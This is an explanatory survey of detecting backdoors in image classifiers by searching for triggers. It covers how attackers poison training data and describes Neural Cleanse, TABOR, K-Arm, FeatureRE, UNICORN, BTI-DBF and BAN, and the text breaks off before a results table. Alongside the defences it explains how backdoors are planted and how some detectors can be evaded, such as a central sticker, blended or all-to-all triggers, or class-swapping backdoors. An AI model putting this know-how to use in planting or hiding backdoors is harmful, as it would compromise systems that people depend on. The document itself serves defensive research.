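# Detecting backdoors in neural networks from a few clean samples by searching for the trigger

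## Backdoors, triggers and what an inspector with little data can do

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour hidden by an attacker that appears only when an input carries a particular change, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies any face as Bill Gates whenever a specific symbol appears in the picture. Most backdoor research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

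Backdoors usually enter a network through the supply chain. Training a large network costs more than many developers can afford, so they pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what a dishonest trainer could do in that position. The user supplies a network design and training data, gets back the trained parameters, and accepts them if the model is accurate enough on a validation set of images she has kept private. Gu and his co-authors trained digit recognisers on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, and added copies of some images with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. On clean images, the resulting models' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest baseline's, and some were slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, the models gave the attacker's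 label more than 99.9% of the time. The user's validation set contains only clean images, so the backdoored model passes her check. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their backdoored traffic-sign detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Nobody knows how common backdoors are outside laboratories. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that a commercial scanner checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a public repository, and raised about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Some of these were network structures that look like backdoors, but no public analysis has yet shown that anyone can trigger them. The findings are a reason to inspect models, but they can't be used to estimate how many contain backdoors.

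### The developer's position

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the inspector's problem in its most constrained form. A developer receives a finished image classifier from a supplier she does not trust and wants to build it into a safety-critical system, such as a self-driving car. She must decide whether to use it before the system reaches any user. She has a small set of clean samples (ordinary inputs without a trigger) but not the training data, and only one copy of the model, with no means of training others for comparison. She can run the model but cannot examine its internals, because it came as an executable or sits behind a web interface.

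These restrictions rule out most known defences. Some filter incoming inputs for triggers, which helps only once the system is running. Others search the training set for doctored examples, but Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that this is impossible when the whole training process took place elsewhere.

The ban on looking inside the model is the most debatable restriction, because a developer who downloads a model from a public repository usually has its parameters. The need for a few clean samples is much less controversial. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a trusted set of benign samples a standard assumption. But in the DeBackdoor scenario the attacker supplies those samples with the model, so a careful developer would want at least some images of her own.

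### Which label the attacker wants

Write f for the model, x for an image, y for its true label and x' for the same image with the trigger applied. A backdoored model satisfies two conditions:

f(x) = y and f(x') = φ(y)

Here φ is a rule that maps each true label to a target label, the class the attacker wants the network to assign to the triggered image. Three such rules recur in the literature.

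- In an all-to-one attack, φ(y) = t for every y. Any image with the trigger gets the one label t.
- In an all-to-all attack, each class goes to its own wrong label. The usual version shifts every label by one, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4 and a triggered 9 becomes a 0.
- In a one-to-one attack, only images from one source class s change, and they all go to t. A triggered stop sign becomes a speed-limit sign while a triggered yield sign stays a yield sign.

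Gu and his co-authors tried the one-to-one attack on all 90 ordered pairs of digits and also tried an all-to-all attack. The all-to-all model mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits as the attacker intended, so the more complicated rule barely reduced the attack's success.

### What a trigger looks like

The simplest trigger is a patch, and one formula describes it:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The formula applies to each pixel separately. The pattern p holds the trigger's pixel values. Where the mask m is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where m is 0, the image is unchanged. Popovic and colleagues take this definition from Neural Cleanse. The table applies the formula to a four-pixel greyscale image, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The patch covers only the bottom right pixel. The last column uses the same pattern with m = 0.2 everywhere.

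| Pixel | Image x | Pattern p | Patch mask m | x' with the patch | x' with m = 0.2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Top right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Bottom left | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Bottom right | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The patch changes one pixel a great deal. The fractional mask changes all four a little, which makes it a blended trigger. The types that matter for the detectors are these:

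- A patch trigger overwrites a small region of the image, like a sticker.
- A blended trigger mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a cartoon of Hello Kitty and a square of random noise.
- A filter trigger recolours the whole image, for instance into a photographic negative or a vintage-style print.
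- A warped trigger bends the image slightly. Nguyen and Tran introduced it in *WaNet* (2021), having found that people are bad at noticing subtle warping and that networks are very good at it.
- A learned-noise trigger is faint noise from a second network, which the attacker trains to produce a different pattern for each image.
- A natural-object trigger is something that ordinary photographs already contain. In one of the DeBackdoor tests it is a green meadow: the model mislabels rams in green meadows and gets all other rams right.

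Warped and learned-noise triggers are sample-specific, meaning that they change the pixels differently in each image, so no single pattern p describes them. The process that produces the changes, such as the grid of displacements that defines a warp, stays the same. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, conclude that many classical tools for reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but struggle with sample-specific triggers. Abad and colleagues found that most published evaluations of defences use simple, visible patches, which are the easier case.

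### Measuring whether a trigger works

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of inputs that receive the target label once the trigger is on them:

ASR = (number of samples with f(x') = φ(y)) / (number of samples)

Suppose an inspector has ten photographs of traffic signs, one of which shows a speed-limit sign, and applies a candidate trigger for the label "speed limit" to all ten. If the model then labels seven of them "speed limit", including the real speed-limit sign, the ASR is 7/10, or 70%. Some papers exclude images that already belong to the target class, which would give 6/9, or 67%. Popovic and colleagues include them so that the denominator is the same for every label. They note that the difference hardly matters when the ASR is close to 100%, as attackers generally want, and say that most attacks require more than 95%.

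The ASR an inspector measures depends on the labelling scheme, because she does not know φ. Suppose she has ten images, one of each digit, and has found the attacker's exact trigger. If the attack is all-to-one, all ten images get the same label and the ASR for that label is 100%. If it is all-to-all, only the 6 becomes a 7, so the ASR for the label 7 is 10%, and it is no higher for any other label. If it is one-to-one from 3 to 7, the ASR for the label 7 is 20%, because the 3 becomes a 7 and the 7 was one already. For all-to-all attacks, Popovic and colleagues avoid this problem by running the search on clean samples from one class at a time. The right trigger then scores close to 100% again, but with ten classes there are 90 source-target pairs to try instead of ten labels.

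A worse difficulty is that ASR changes in jumps. With ten images, it can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Suppose the model gives a triggered stop sign a probability of 0.70 for "stop" and 0.10 for "speed limit", and a small change to the trigger shifts these to 0.52 and 0.40. The trigger has improved, but the label is still "stop", so the ASR is unchanged. The same is true of nearly every small change to a poor trigger, so an inspector who starts from a random pattern with an ASR of zero cannot use the ASR to tell which changes help. Using more images makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them, and it slows each measurement. Detectors therefore optimise a proxy, a score that varies smoothly and rises as the trigger improves, even before any label changes.

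### How much data, how much of the model

Security researchers usually distinguish white-box access, where the inspector can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, from black-box access, where she can only submit inputs and read outputs. Abad and colleagues include the training data in white-box access. For comparing detectors, it is more useful to treat access to the data and access to the model separately, because a method can require a lot of one and little of the other.

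The inspector with the most data has the full training set. Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor use only a handful of clean samples of the kind the model was built for. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a detector for classifiers built on CLIP (a model that matches pictures with text), instead needs about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's own domain. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) needs no images, and the inspector queries only the model's head, the final part that turns internal features into class scores. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method with one variant that takes a single image per class and another that makes its own images out of random ones.

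The most useful kind of access to the model is access to its gradients. A gradient gives, for every pixel of a candidate trigger at once, the direction in which a small change would raise the target label's score. Without gradients, an inspector could estimate the same thing by changing each value slightly and running the model again, but even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image would require this for 3,072 values. If the model returns class probabilities, she can learn from small changes in the output, such as a rise from 0.10 to 0.12. If it returns only the predicted label, she learns something only when the label changes, so she again faces the full problem of jumps.

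Detection methods that need little data may still need access to the model's internals. CLIP-Inspector works with outside images but requires the model's weights. Head Random Probing needs no images or gradients, but the inspector must be able to feed inputs directly into the last part of the network, which a sealed executable would not allow.

### Searching from a description

An inspector can train a detector, as one trains a spam filter. Goldblum and colleagues describe a well-known example, MNTD. The inspector trains many clean and backdoored models, runs a set of query images through all of them, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. She also improves the query images during this process. *ArcGen* (2025), a recent detector of this type, needs only class probabilities from the suspect model, but it assumes that the inspector knows the general distribution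 of the training data and can train her own models.

The developer with one model and a few pictures has no triggered inputs and no known backdoored models, so she has nothing to train a detector on. With a bigger budget she could train one on backdoors she invented, but Popovic and colleagues argue that such a detector works only to the extent that those backdoors resemble what real attackers do. Goldblum and colleagues are more hopeful, noting that MNTD appears to detect backdoors in network designs that were absent from its training. But I know of no reason why a detector that can handle an unfamiliar network design should also be able to handle an unfamiliar trigger.

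Even if the inspector has not seen the attacker's trigger, she can describe a family it might belong to, such as all patches up to a given size. This description, called a search template, turns detection into a search problem. The general procedure, trigger inversion, uses optimisation to reconstruct a working trigger from the model.

1. Choose a search template and a limit on how much the trigger may change an image.
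2. Pick a label and start from some candidate trigger, often a random one.
3. Apply the candidate to the clean samples, run the model, and score how strongly the results lean towards the chosen label.
4. Alter the candidate to improve the score, and repeat until it stops improving or the budget runs out.
5. Do the same for every other label, then decide whether any of the triggers is too good for a clean model.

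There are two main ways to decide whether a trigger found by the search means the model is backdoored. The first is to check whether its success rate is suspiciously high. DeBackdoor's usual cut-off is 95% on its smooth version of the attack success rate (ASR), on the grounds that a backdoored model must by definition have a trigger with a high success rate. The second is to check whether the trigger is suspiciously small. An attacker trains the model to change its answer when a few pixels change, so reaching the attacker's label should take a smaller alteration than reaching any other. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a label whose trigger is abnormally small.

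Both tests depend on the limit in the first step, because a patch that covers half the picture can change how a model classifies almost any image, whether or not the model has a backdoor. A search can find only triggers that its template covers, or patterns close enough to have the same effect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US government research programme on backdoor detection, adds two weak points: several triggers that share a target label, and triggers that look just like harmless features of the data.

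Finding a working trigger also does not prove that someone attacked the model. Popovic and colleagues count any highly effective trigger as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. Some owners plant triggers in their own models as watermarks, to prove ownership if someone steals the model, and a trigger search may well find these watermarks.

### Scoring the detectors

A detector gives each model a score and flags the model as backdoored if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and three clean ones score 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.95, the detector flags one of the three backdoored models and none of the clean ones. With a threshold of 0.50, it flags all three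 backdoored models and one of the three clean ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The six models form nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored model scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.60 and the clean model 0.70, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

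A high AUROC gives limited reassurance to the developer, who has one model and one score. Even a perfect AUROC means only that some threshold would have separated the backdoored models from the clean ones in the experiment, and she has to choose her threshold in advance. False alarms are also a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. If ten of 1,000 models are backdoored, a false positive rate of 5% produces about 50 false alarms, five times the number of real backdoors. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on defences do not discuss what happens when the defence is applied to a clean model.

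## Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest patch that works

Neural Cleanse dates from 2019, and many later detectors modify it. It finds the smallest working patch for each label and flags any label whose patch is abnormally small.

Wang and colleagues justify this with a simple bound. Suppose an attacker's sticker covers 16 pixels and makes the network classify every traffic sign as "speed limit". The smallest patch that moves any image to that label then covers at most 16 pixels. The other labels have no such trigger. To make a clean network classify stop signs, yield signs and no-entry signs all as "roundabout", the inspector must cover much more of each picture.

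### The search for a mask and a pattern

For a given label t, the inspector adjusts the mask m and the pattern p to minimise

(average cross-entropy towards t) + λ·|m|

She computes the average over clean images that carry the candidate trigger. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers, and here it is low when the model gives t a high probability. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so a solid 4×4 patch has size 16. The weight λ sets the penalty for each extra pixel.

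Gradient descent cannot make small adjustments to a mask that contains only zeros and ones, so Wang and colleagues let each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each step uses the gradient to update all the mask and pattern values at once. Computing this gradient requires white-box access to the network.

If λ is too low, the search can return a patch that covers half the image, and if it is too high, the best mask is empty. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of the clean images, which means all of them if there are fewer than 100. Raising λ shrinks the mask, and lowering it lets the success rate recover. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold.

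### Cross-entropy as a proxy for the attack success rate

For one image, the cross-entropy is −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the target label. The triggered stop sign's "speed limit" probability rose from 0.10 to 0.40, so its loss fell from 2.30 to 0.92, even though the predicted label did not change.

A low enough loss also guarantees a high ASR. If the network doesn't classify an image as the target label, q is at most 0.5 for that image, which adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. So if the average loss is 0.07, at most about 10% of the images can be classified as something else, and the ASR is at least about 90%.

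At higher losses, the two measures can give very different results. The table compares candidate triggers on ten images. For trigger B, assume some other label has probability 0.45 on every image.

| Trigger | q on nine images | q on the tenth image | Average loss | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 90% |
| A after more optimisation | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 90% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0% |

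Trigger B has a lower loss than trigger A, although A succeeds on nine images and B on none. The one image on which A fails accounts for 95% of A's loss. Further optimisation nearly halves that loss without changing any predicted label. The same image also dominates the gradient. Each image's gradient with respect to the target label's score has size 1 − q, where q is the probability the network gives that label. This size is 1.0 for the failed image and totals 0.45 for the other nine.

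Neural Cleanse partly compensates by using the true success rate to adjust λ. But the loss still determines the direction of each step, and in a small sample, one image that is hard to flip to the target label can keep the success rate below 99% and force the mask to grow. CLIP-Inspector replaces cross-entropy with an objective that maximises the average margin, which is the target label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. DeBackdoor passes each margin through a smooth step function, which limits how much any one image can contribute.

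### The outlier test

The search always returns a patch, even for a clean model, so the inspector needs a rule for what counts as abnormally small. Suppose the search on a ten-label model gives mask sizes of 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80.

1. The median size is 69, halfway between 68 and 70.
2. The distances from the median are 54, 9, 7, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11.
3. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.5.
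4. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 9.64. This constant makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.
5. The smallest mask scores 54 / 9.64, or about 5.6.

Wang and colleagues call this score the anomaly index and flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. A standard deviation would work less well here because the outlier inflates it. The standard deviation of these ten sizes is 17.6, which puts the smallest mask only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

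With a fixed cut-off, false alarms become more likely as the number of labels grows. If clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than 2 standard deviations below the centre, and ten labels would have a 21% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a paper on detecting attacks with several target labels, raises the threshold as the number of comparisons grows. For a 5% false alarm rate, its formula gives a threshold of about 2.6 for ten comparisons and about 3.9 for 1,283.

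Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the test cannot work with two labels. The median lies halfway between the two sizes, so each size's distance from it equals the median absolute deviation. The index is then 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however small the attacker's trigger is.

### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, each with one target label, and a clean counterpart of each. They made four of the backdoored models with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two, the "Trojan" models, came from other researchers, who had designed the triggers to strongly activate particular neurons.

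| Model | Labels | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the recovered mask | Images in the smaller test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 5,000 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 6,315 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 32,075 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 325 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 5,000 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 5,000 |

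Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean model had one below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 labels in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square. In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the real one. In the Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere and was about a tenth of the size, but it still worked. An inspector can therefore detect a backdoor without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

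These experiments all used more than a handful of images. The main runs used the training set, which for traffic signs meant 35,288 images. The appendix repeats them with half of each test set, as in the table's last column. Again, all the backdoored models scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2. The smallest of these samples, for PubFig, still had about five images per person. Xiang and colleagues later ran the same kind of patch search on 20 images per class.

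The original results are now mainly of historical interest, and Neural Cleanse has performed worse in later tests. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four deep architectures and two datasets, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The trigger covered 3.5% of the picture, well within the range Neural Cleanse should handle. The method classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs. In two pairs it flagged the clean model as well, and in the other five it missed the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct, but they tested only one pair per setting.

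### Large, faint and many-label triggers

Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker's trigger is small and that most labels have no backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested the size assumption on traffic signs by enlarging the white square from 4×4 pixels to 16×16, a quarter of the picture, and the recovered mask grew with it. Once the square was larger than 14×14, or 19% of the picture, the mask was no smaller than those of other labels, and the index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the picture on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of labels, because a clean label needs a larger patch when there are more labels, so a larger trigger still stands out.

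The size penalty treats blended triggers as large changes even when people can barely see them. On a 32×32 image, an overlay with m = 0.2 everywhere has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, which is larger than the 196 of a solid 14×14 patch. The search might still find a compact pattern that sets off the same backdoor, as it did for the Trojan models, but there is no guarantee that one exists. In the CLIP-Inspector experiments, which used mostly faint or image-wide triggers, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing. The paper attributes this to the size penalty, which pushes a few pixels to extreme values and so cannot reproduce a faint change to all of them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, raise a similar objection for changes of image style, which led to searches among the network's internal features.

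The comparison between labels fails when an attack has several target labels. Suppose five of the ten labels have backdoors, and the mask sizes are 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 44 and the median absolute deviation is 28.5, so the smallest mask scores only 0.7. The model passes the test, even though an inspector who looked at the list would see that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues had this problem on traffic signs when more than eight of the 43 labels had their own triggers. The search still recovered a working trigger for each backdoored label, and all of these triggers were smaller than those of the clean labels.

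An all-to-all attack can also defeat the search. With ten classes, even the attacker's exact trigger has an ASR of only about 10% for any one label, far below the 99% the search requires. Xiang and colleagues compared ordinary all-to-one attacks with attacks that sent each class to a randomly assigned wrong label. Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell from 55% to 30% on CIFAR-10, from 85% to 35% on GTSRB, and from 85% to 15% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. It also falsely flagged 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 models.

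The obvious fix is to search each pair of source and target classes separately, which Wang and colleagues did successfully for a one-to-one attack on MNIST. But some classes look so alike that a small change to an image switches any model's prediction from one to the other. Xiang and colleagues applied an outlier test directly to the triggers for all class pairs, and it flagged every backdoored model but also all ten clean ones. Their own method checks whether a trigger found for one pair works on other pairs, as it should if the attacker used the same trigger for all of them. It detected between 95% and 100% of the all-to-all attacks and falsely flagged 10% to 20% of the clean models. Xiang and colleagues also advise against requiring a 100% success rate during the search, because a real trigger often doesn't reach that rate on a given pair.

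### TABOR: penalising implausible masks

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, kept the search and the outlier test but changed what the search looks for. They had examined the false triggers that Neural Cleanse found in traffic-sign models. Many were huge, or scattered across the picture, or sat on top of the sign itself. Others covered the real trigger along with a lot of irrelevant pixels. TABOR adds a penalty for each fault:

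- The size penalty grows with the mask and with any leftover pattern outside it.
- The scatter penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so a compact block costs less than the same number of isolated pixels.
- The blocking penalty is high if the model can no longer recognise the object once the masked area is blanked out.
- The overlay penalty is high if the trigger alone, on an otherwise blank image, does not produce the target label.

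Guo and colleagues also replaced mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines size, scatter and three success rates. They tested 20 triggers on traffic signs and 20 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, varying the trigger's shape, size and corner. They report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and flagged the clean traffic-sign model, whereas TABOR correctly identified whether a backdoor existed but often flagged extra labels.

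The F1 score measures how well a recovered mask matches the real trigger's area, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For an 8×8 white square on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse scored 0.58 and TABOR 0.97. Small logos on ImageNet pictures were much harder to recover. For one of them, Neural Cleanse scored 0.24 and TABOR 0.02.

TABOR's penalties are based on a guess about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only simple shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, reasoning that a sticker in the middle might hide something important. An attacker who knows this can put the sticker in the middle. TABOR also needs more access than its stated scenario allows. The user supposedly sees only output probabilities, but the optimiser, Adam, requires gradients.

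### K-Arm: spending effort on promising labels

Searching every label thoroughly is slow. Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours for YouTube Face, and searching class pairs multiplies the work by roughly the number of labels. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the target label by running about ten iterations on every label, then continuing only with the 100 smallest masks and a random sample for comparison. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found models in which the target label's mask was still among the largest after ten iterations, so this shortcut discarded the target label.

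K-Arm treats the choice of label as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines when each play gives a little information about one machine. Each label is an "arm", as is each class pair if necessary.

1. Give each arm two rounds of optimisation. A round ends when the search finds a smaller mask that still has at least 99% success, or gives up after ten passes through the data.
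2. For each further round, pick an arm at random with probability 0.3. Otherwise pick the one with the highest priority, which combines how fast its mask has been shrinking with how small it already is.
3. Stop when a mask is small enough or time runs out, and flag the model if the smallest mask is below a fixed size, 300 for the TrojAI models.

The random choices let the method return to a target label whose search started slowly. The fixed size limit replaces the outlier test, so the method does not need most labels to be clean, but someone has to choose a limit that suits the type of image.

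Shen and colleagues added two refinements. The first, pre-screening, drops labels that rarely get high scores on clean images, because training on triggered images tends to raise the target label's score even without the trigger. On ImageNet this reduced 1,000 labels to 20. The second, a symmetry check, helps avoid mistaking naturally similar classes for backdoored ones. If a small patch turns class 4 into class 20, and an equally small one turns 20 into 4, the classes probably look alike, since a planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. An attacker could presumably evade this check by planting a backdoor that swaps two classes.

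The table gives AUROC and average time per model on the training sets from the first four rounds of the US government's TrojAI programme. Shen and colleagues had fewer than 20 clean images per class, and left out filter triggers because some methods could not handle them. From round 2 onwards, the K-Arm figures include both refinements.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
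| Neural Cleanse | 0.73 (10 min) | unfinished after 8 h | unfinished after 8 h | unfinished after 8 h |
| TABOR | 0.81 (19 min) | 0.59 (over 8 h) | 0.57 (over 8 h) | 0.55 (over 9 h) |
| K-Arm | 0.90 (5 min) | 0.89 (6 min) | 0.91 (5 min) | 0.89 (3 min) |

K-Arm was both faster and more accurate. Shen and colleagues think exhaustive optimisation reduces accuracy because it eventually finds small natural triggers for clean labels too. The symmetry check alone raised the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.13 in rounds 2 to 4. Still, in about 10% of the backdoored models they sampled, the target label never ended up with the smallest mask.

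K-Arm handles several target labels better than Neural Cleanse does, but how well it does so varies by dataset. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, its detection rate fell from 100% for all-to-one attacks to 45% for all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, from 100% to 75% on GTSRB, and from 90% to 80% on Imagenette. These rates are somewhat inflated because they chose K-Arm's threshold using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored.

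K-Arm also still depends on the trigger being small. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) trained models to assign an unrelated category of natural images to one of the existing classes, so there was no patch to find. They tested K-Arm on 14 clean and 14 backdoored models per dataset. On models trained in the ordinary way, its accuracy was 68% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on Imagenette, the latter no better than guessing.

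## BTI-DBF, BAN and SmoothInv: other trigger types and a single image

Neural Cleanse, TABOR and K-Arm all look for a compact patch of pixels, which poorly describes a trigger that warps the image. Several later methods therefore search a network's features, the numbers it computes between the input pixels and the class scores. Others also look for a patch but use only a few clean images per class, or a single image. All of these later methods use gradients, unlike the black-box detectors B3D and AEVA.

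### FeatureRE and UNICORN: from pixels to features

FeatureRE, introduced in 2022 by Wang and colleagues (not the group behind Neural Cleanse), is based on what a trigger does inside a network. A trigger works on nearly any image, so once the network has detected it, the rest of the image no longer matters. Suppose a layer computes only four features. A triggered stop sign might give 0.3, 1.2, 0.1 and 5.0, and a triggered yield sign 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 5.1. The first three values depend on the sign, but the fourth is about 5 whenever the trigger is present, and that is enough to produce the attacker's label. The features of triggered images therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat slice of feature space. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of networks with six kinds of backdoor and found this pattern in all of them.

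The inspector cuts the network at its last convolutional layer into a first part A, which turns images into features, and a second part B, which turns features into class scores. She then searches for two things at once: a transformation F, which is a second neural network that redraws the image, and a mask m over the features. For a label t, she minimises

cross-entropy towards t of B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·v)

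where v holds the average features of the redrawn images F(x). In other words, she takes an ordinary image's features, overwrites the masked ones with the values that redrawn images typically have, and checks whether the label becomes t. Three limits keep the search honest:

- F(x) must stay close to x.
- The masked features must be nearly the same for all redrawn images.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

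FeatureRE flags the model if the success rate exceeds 80%.

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE with ten clean images per class on 20 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each attack. It classified 98% of the models correctly for patches, 93% for filters, 93% for warps and 95% for patterns that a second network generates for each image. The corresponding figures for K-Arm were 100%, 50%, 73% and 55%. FeatureRE also reached 90% on all-to-all attacks. Its accuracy fell sharply with fewer than ten images per class, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. An attack designed to mix trigger features with ordinary ones cut detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images by seven percentage points.

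The same group, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, then generalised the patch formula itself:

x' = h⁻¹((1 − m)·h(x) + m·p)

The function h translates the image into another representation, the mask m and pattern p act there, and h⁻¹ translates the result back into pixels. If h leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. With other choices of h, the formula can describe a colour filter, a warp or a reduction to fewer colour levels. UNICORN learns h and its inverse as two neural networks, along with m and p.

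A search this flexible needs several limits. Converting an image to the new representation and back must roughly restore it, the mask must be small in that representation, and the triggered image must look like the original. For the most distinctive limit, the inspector combines the suspicious features of a triggered image with the remaining features of a different, randomly chosen image, and requires that the model still give the target label. Wang and colleagues warn that without such a limit, the search returns general transformations unrelated to the backdoor.

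The triggers that UNICORN recovered had an average ASR of 95.6% across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This figure covers only backdoored models, and a network that can redraw an image can also fool a clean classifier. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran UNICORN with its default settings in *BAN*, and it flagged every model, including the clean ones. After they adjusted its limits, it still flagged 20 of 60 clean CIFAR-10 models. Neural Cleanse, which penalizes mask size, flagged none of the 60.

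### BTI-DBF: find what clean predictions need, then change the rest

FeatureRE starts with a label and searches for features that produce it, so it must repeat the search for every label. BTI-DBF, a two-step method published by Xu and colleagues in 2024, starts with the features the network needs for normal classification. An inspector can find these using only clean images, and any backdoor features should be among the rest.

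1. Take the features g(x) just before the final layer and find the mask m that minimises (loss using only m·g(x)) − (loss using only (1 − m)·g(x)). The loss is the cross-entropy towards the image's true label. The features inside the mask should be enough to classify clean images, and the features outside it should be useless for that purpose.
2. Train a generator, a network that alters images, so that each altered image matches its original on the features inside the mask and differs from it as much as possible on the others.

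If the model has a backdoor, the altered images should activate it, and the label the model then gives them is the attacker's target. Neither step uses a target label, so a single search replaces separate searches for each of the 10 or 200 possible labels.

Xu and colleagues found a loophole in the first step. A mask of all ones keeps every feature, so the first loss is low. The second loss is then computed from only zeros, so the final layer gives every image the same scores. With ten classes and roughly equal probabilities, the second loss is about ln 10, or 2.30. This mask therefore gives a good result without separating any features. On one model with a patch backdoor, the mask values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192.

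The repair adds a size penalty, λ·|m|, to the objective, like the one in Neural Cleanse but applied to features. On the same model, this reduced the total to 2,259. The original BTI-DBF detected 5 of 20 patch backdoors and none of 20 blended ones, while the repaired version detected 18 of the patch backdoors and all 20 blended ones. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but anyone can check the loophole from the formula.

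### BAN: disturbing the weights

BAN looks for backdoors by slightly damaging the network's weights instead of changing the image. Backdoored networks react to this damage differently from clean ones.

1. Multiply each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, between 0.7 and 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Choose these numbers with 30 gradient steps that make the network as wrong as possible on clean images.
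2. Compute the feature mask with the repaired BTI-DBF objective.
3. Run clean images through the damaged network, using only the features outside the mask, and count the labels. Flag the model if one label dominates.

In a clean network, the damage spreads errors over many labels. A backdoored network contains a shortcut to the target label, and the most harmful changes tend to activate it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a small four-layer network and 5,000 clean images. After the damage, the backdoored version assigned 3,607 of the images to the target label. The clean version assigned 419, fewer than the 500 expected by chance. For all-to-all attacks, the inspector counts labels separately for each true class. BAN never constructs a trigger, so the inspector learns which label to distrust but not what activates the backdoor.

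The table gives the number of models each method flagged, out of 20 per row. All are CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same design, ResNet18.

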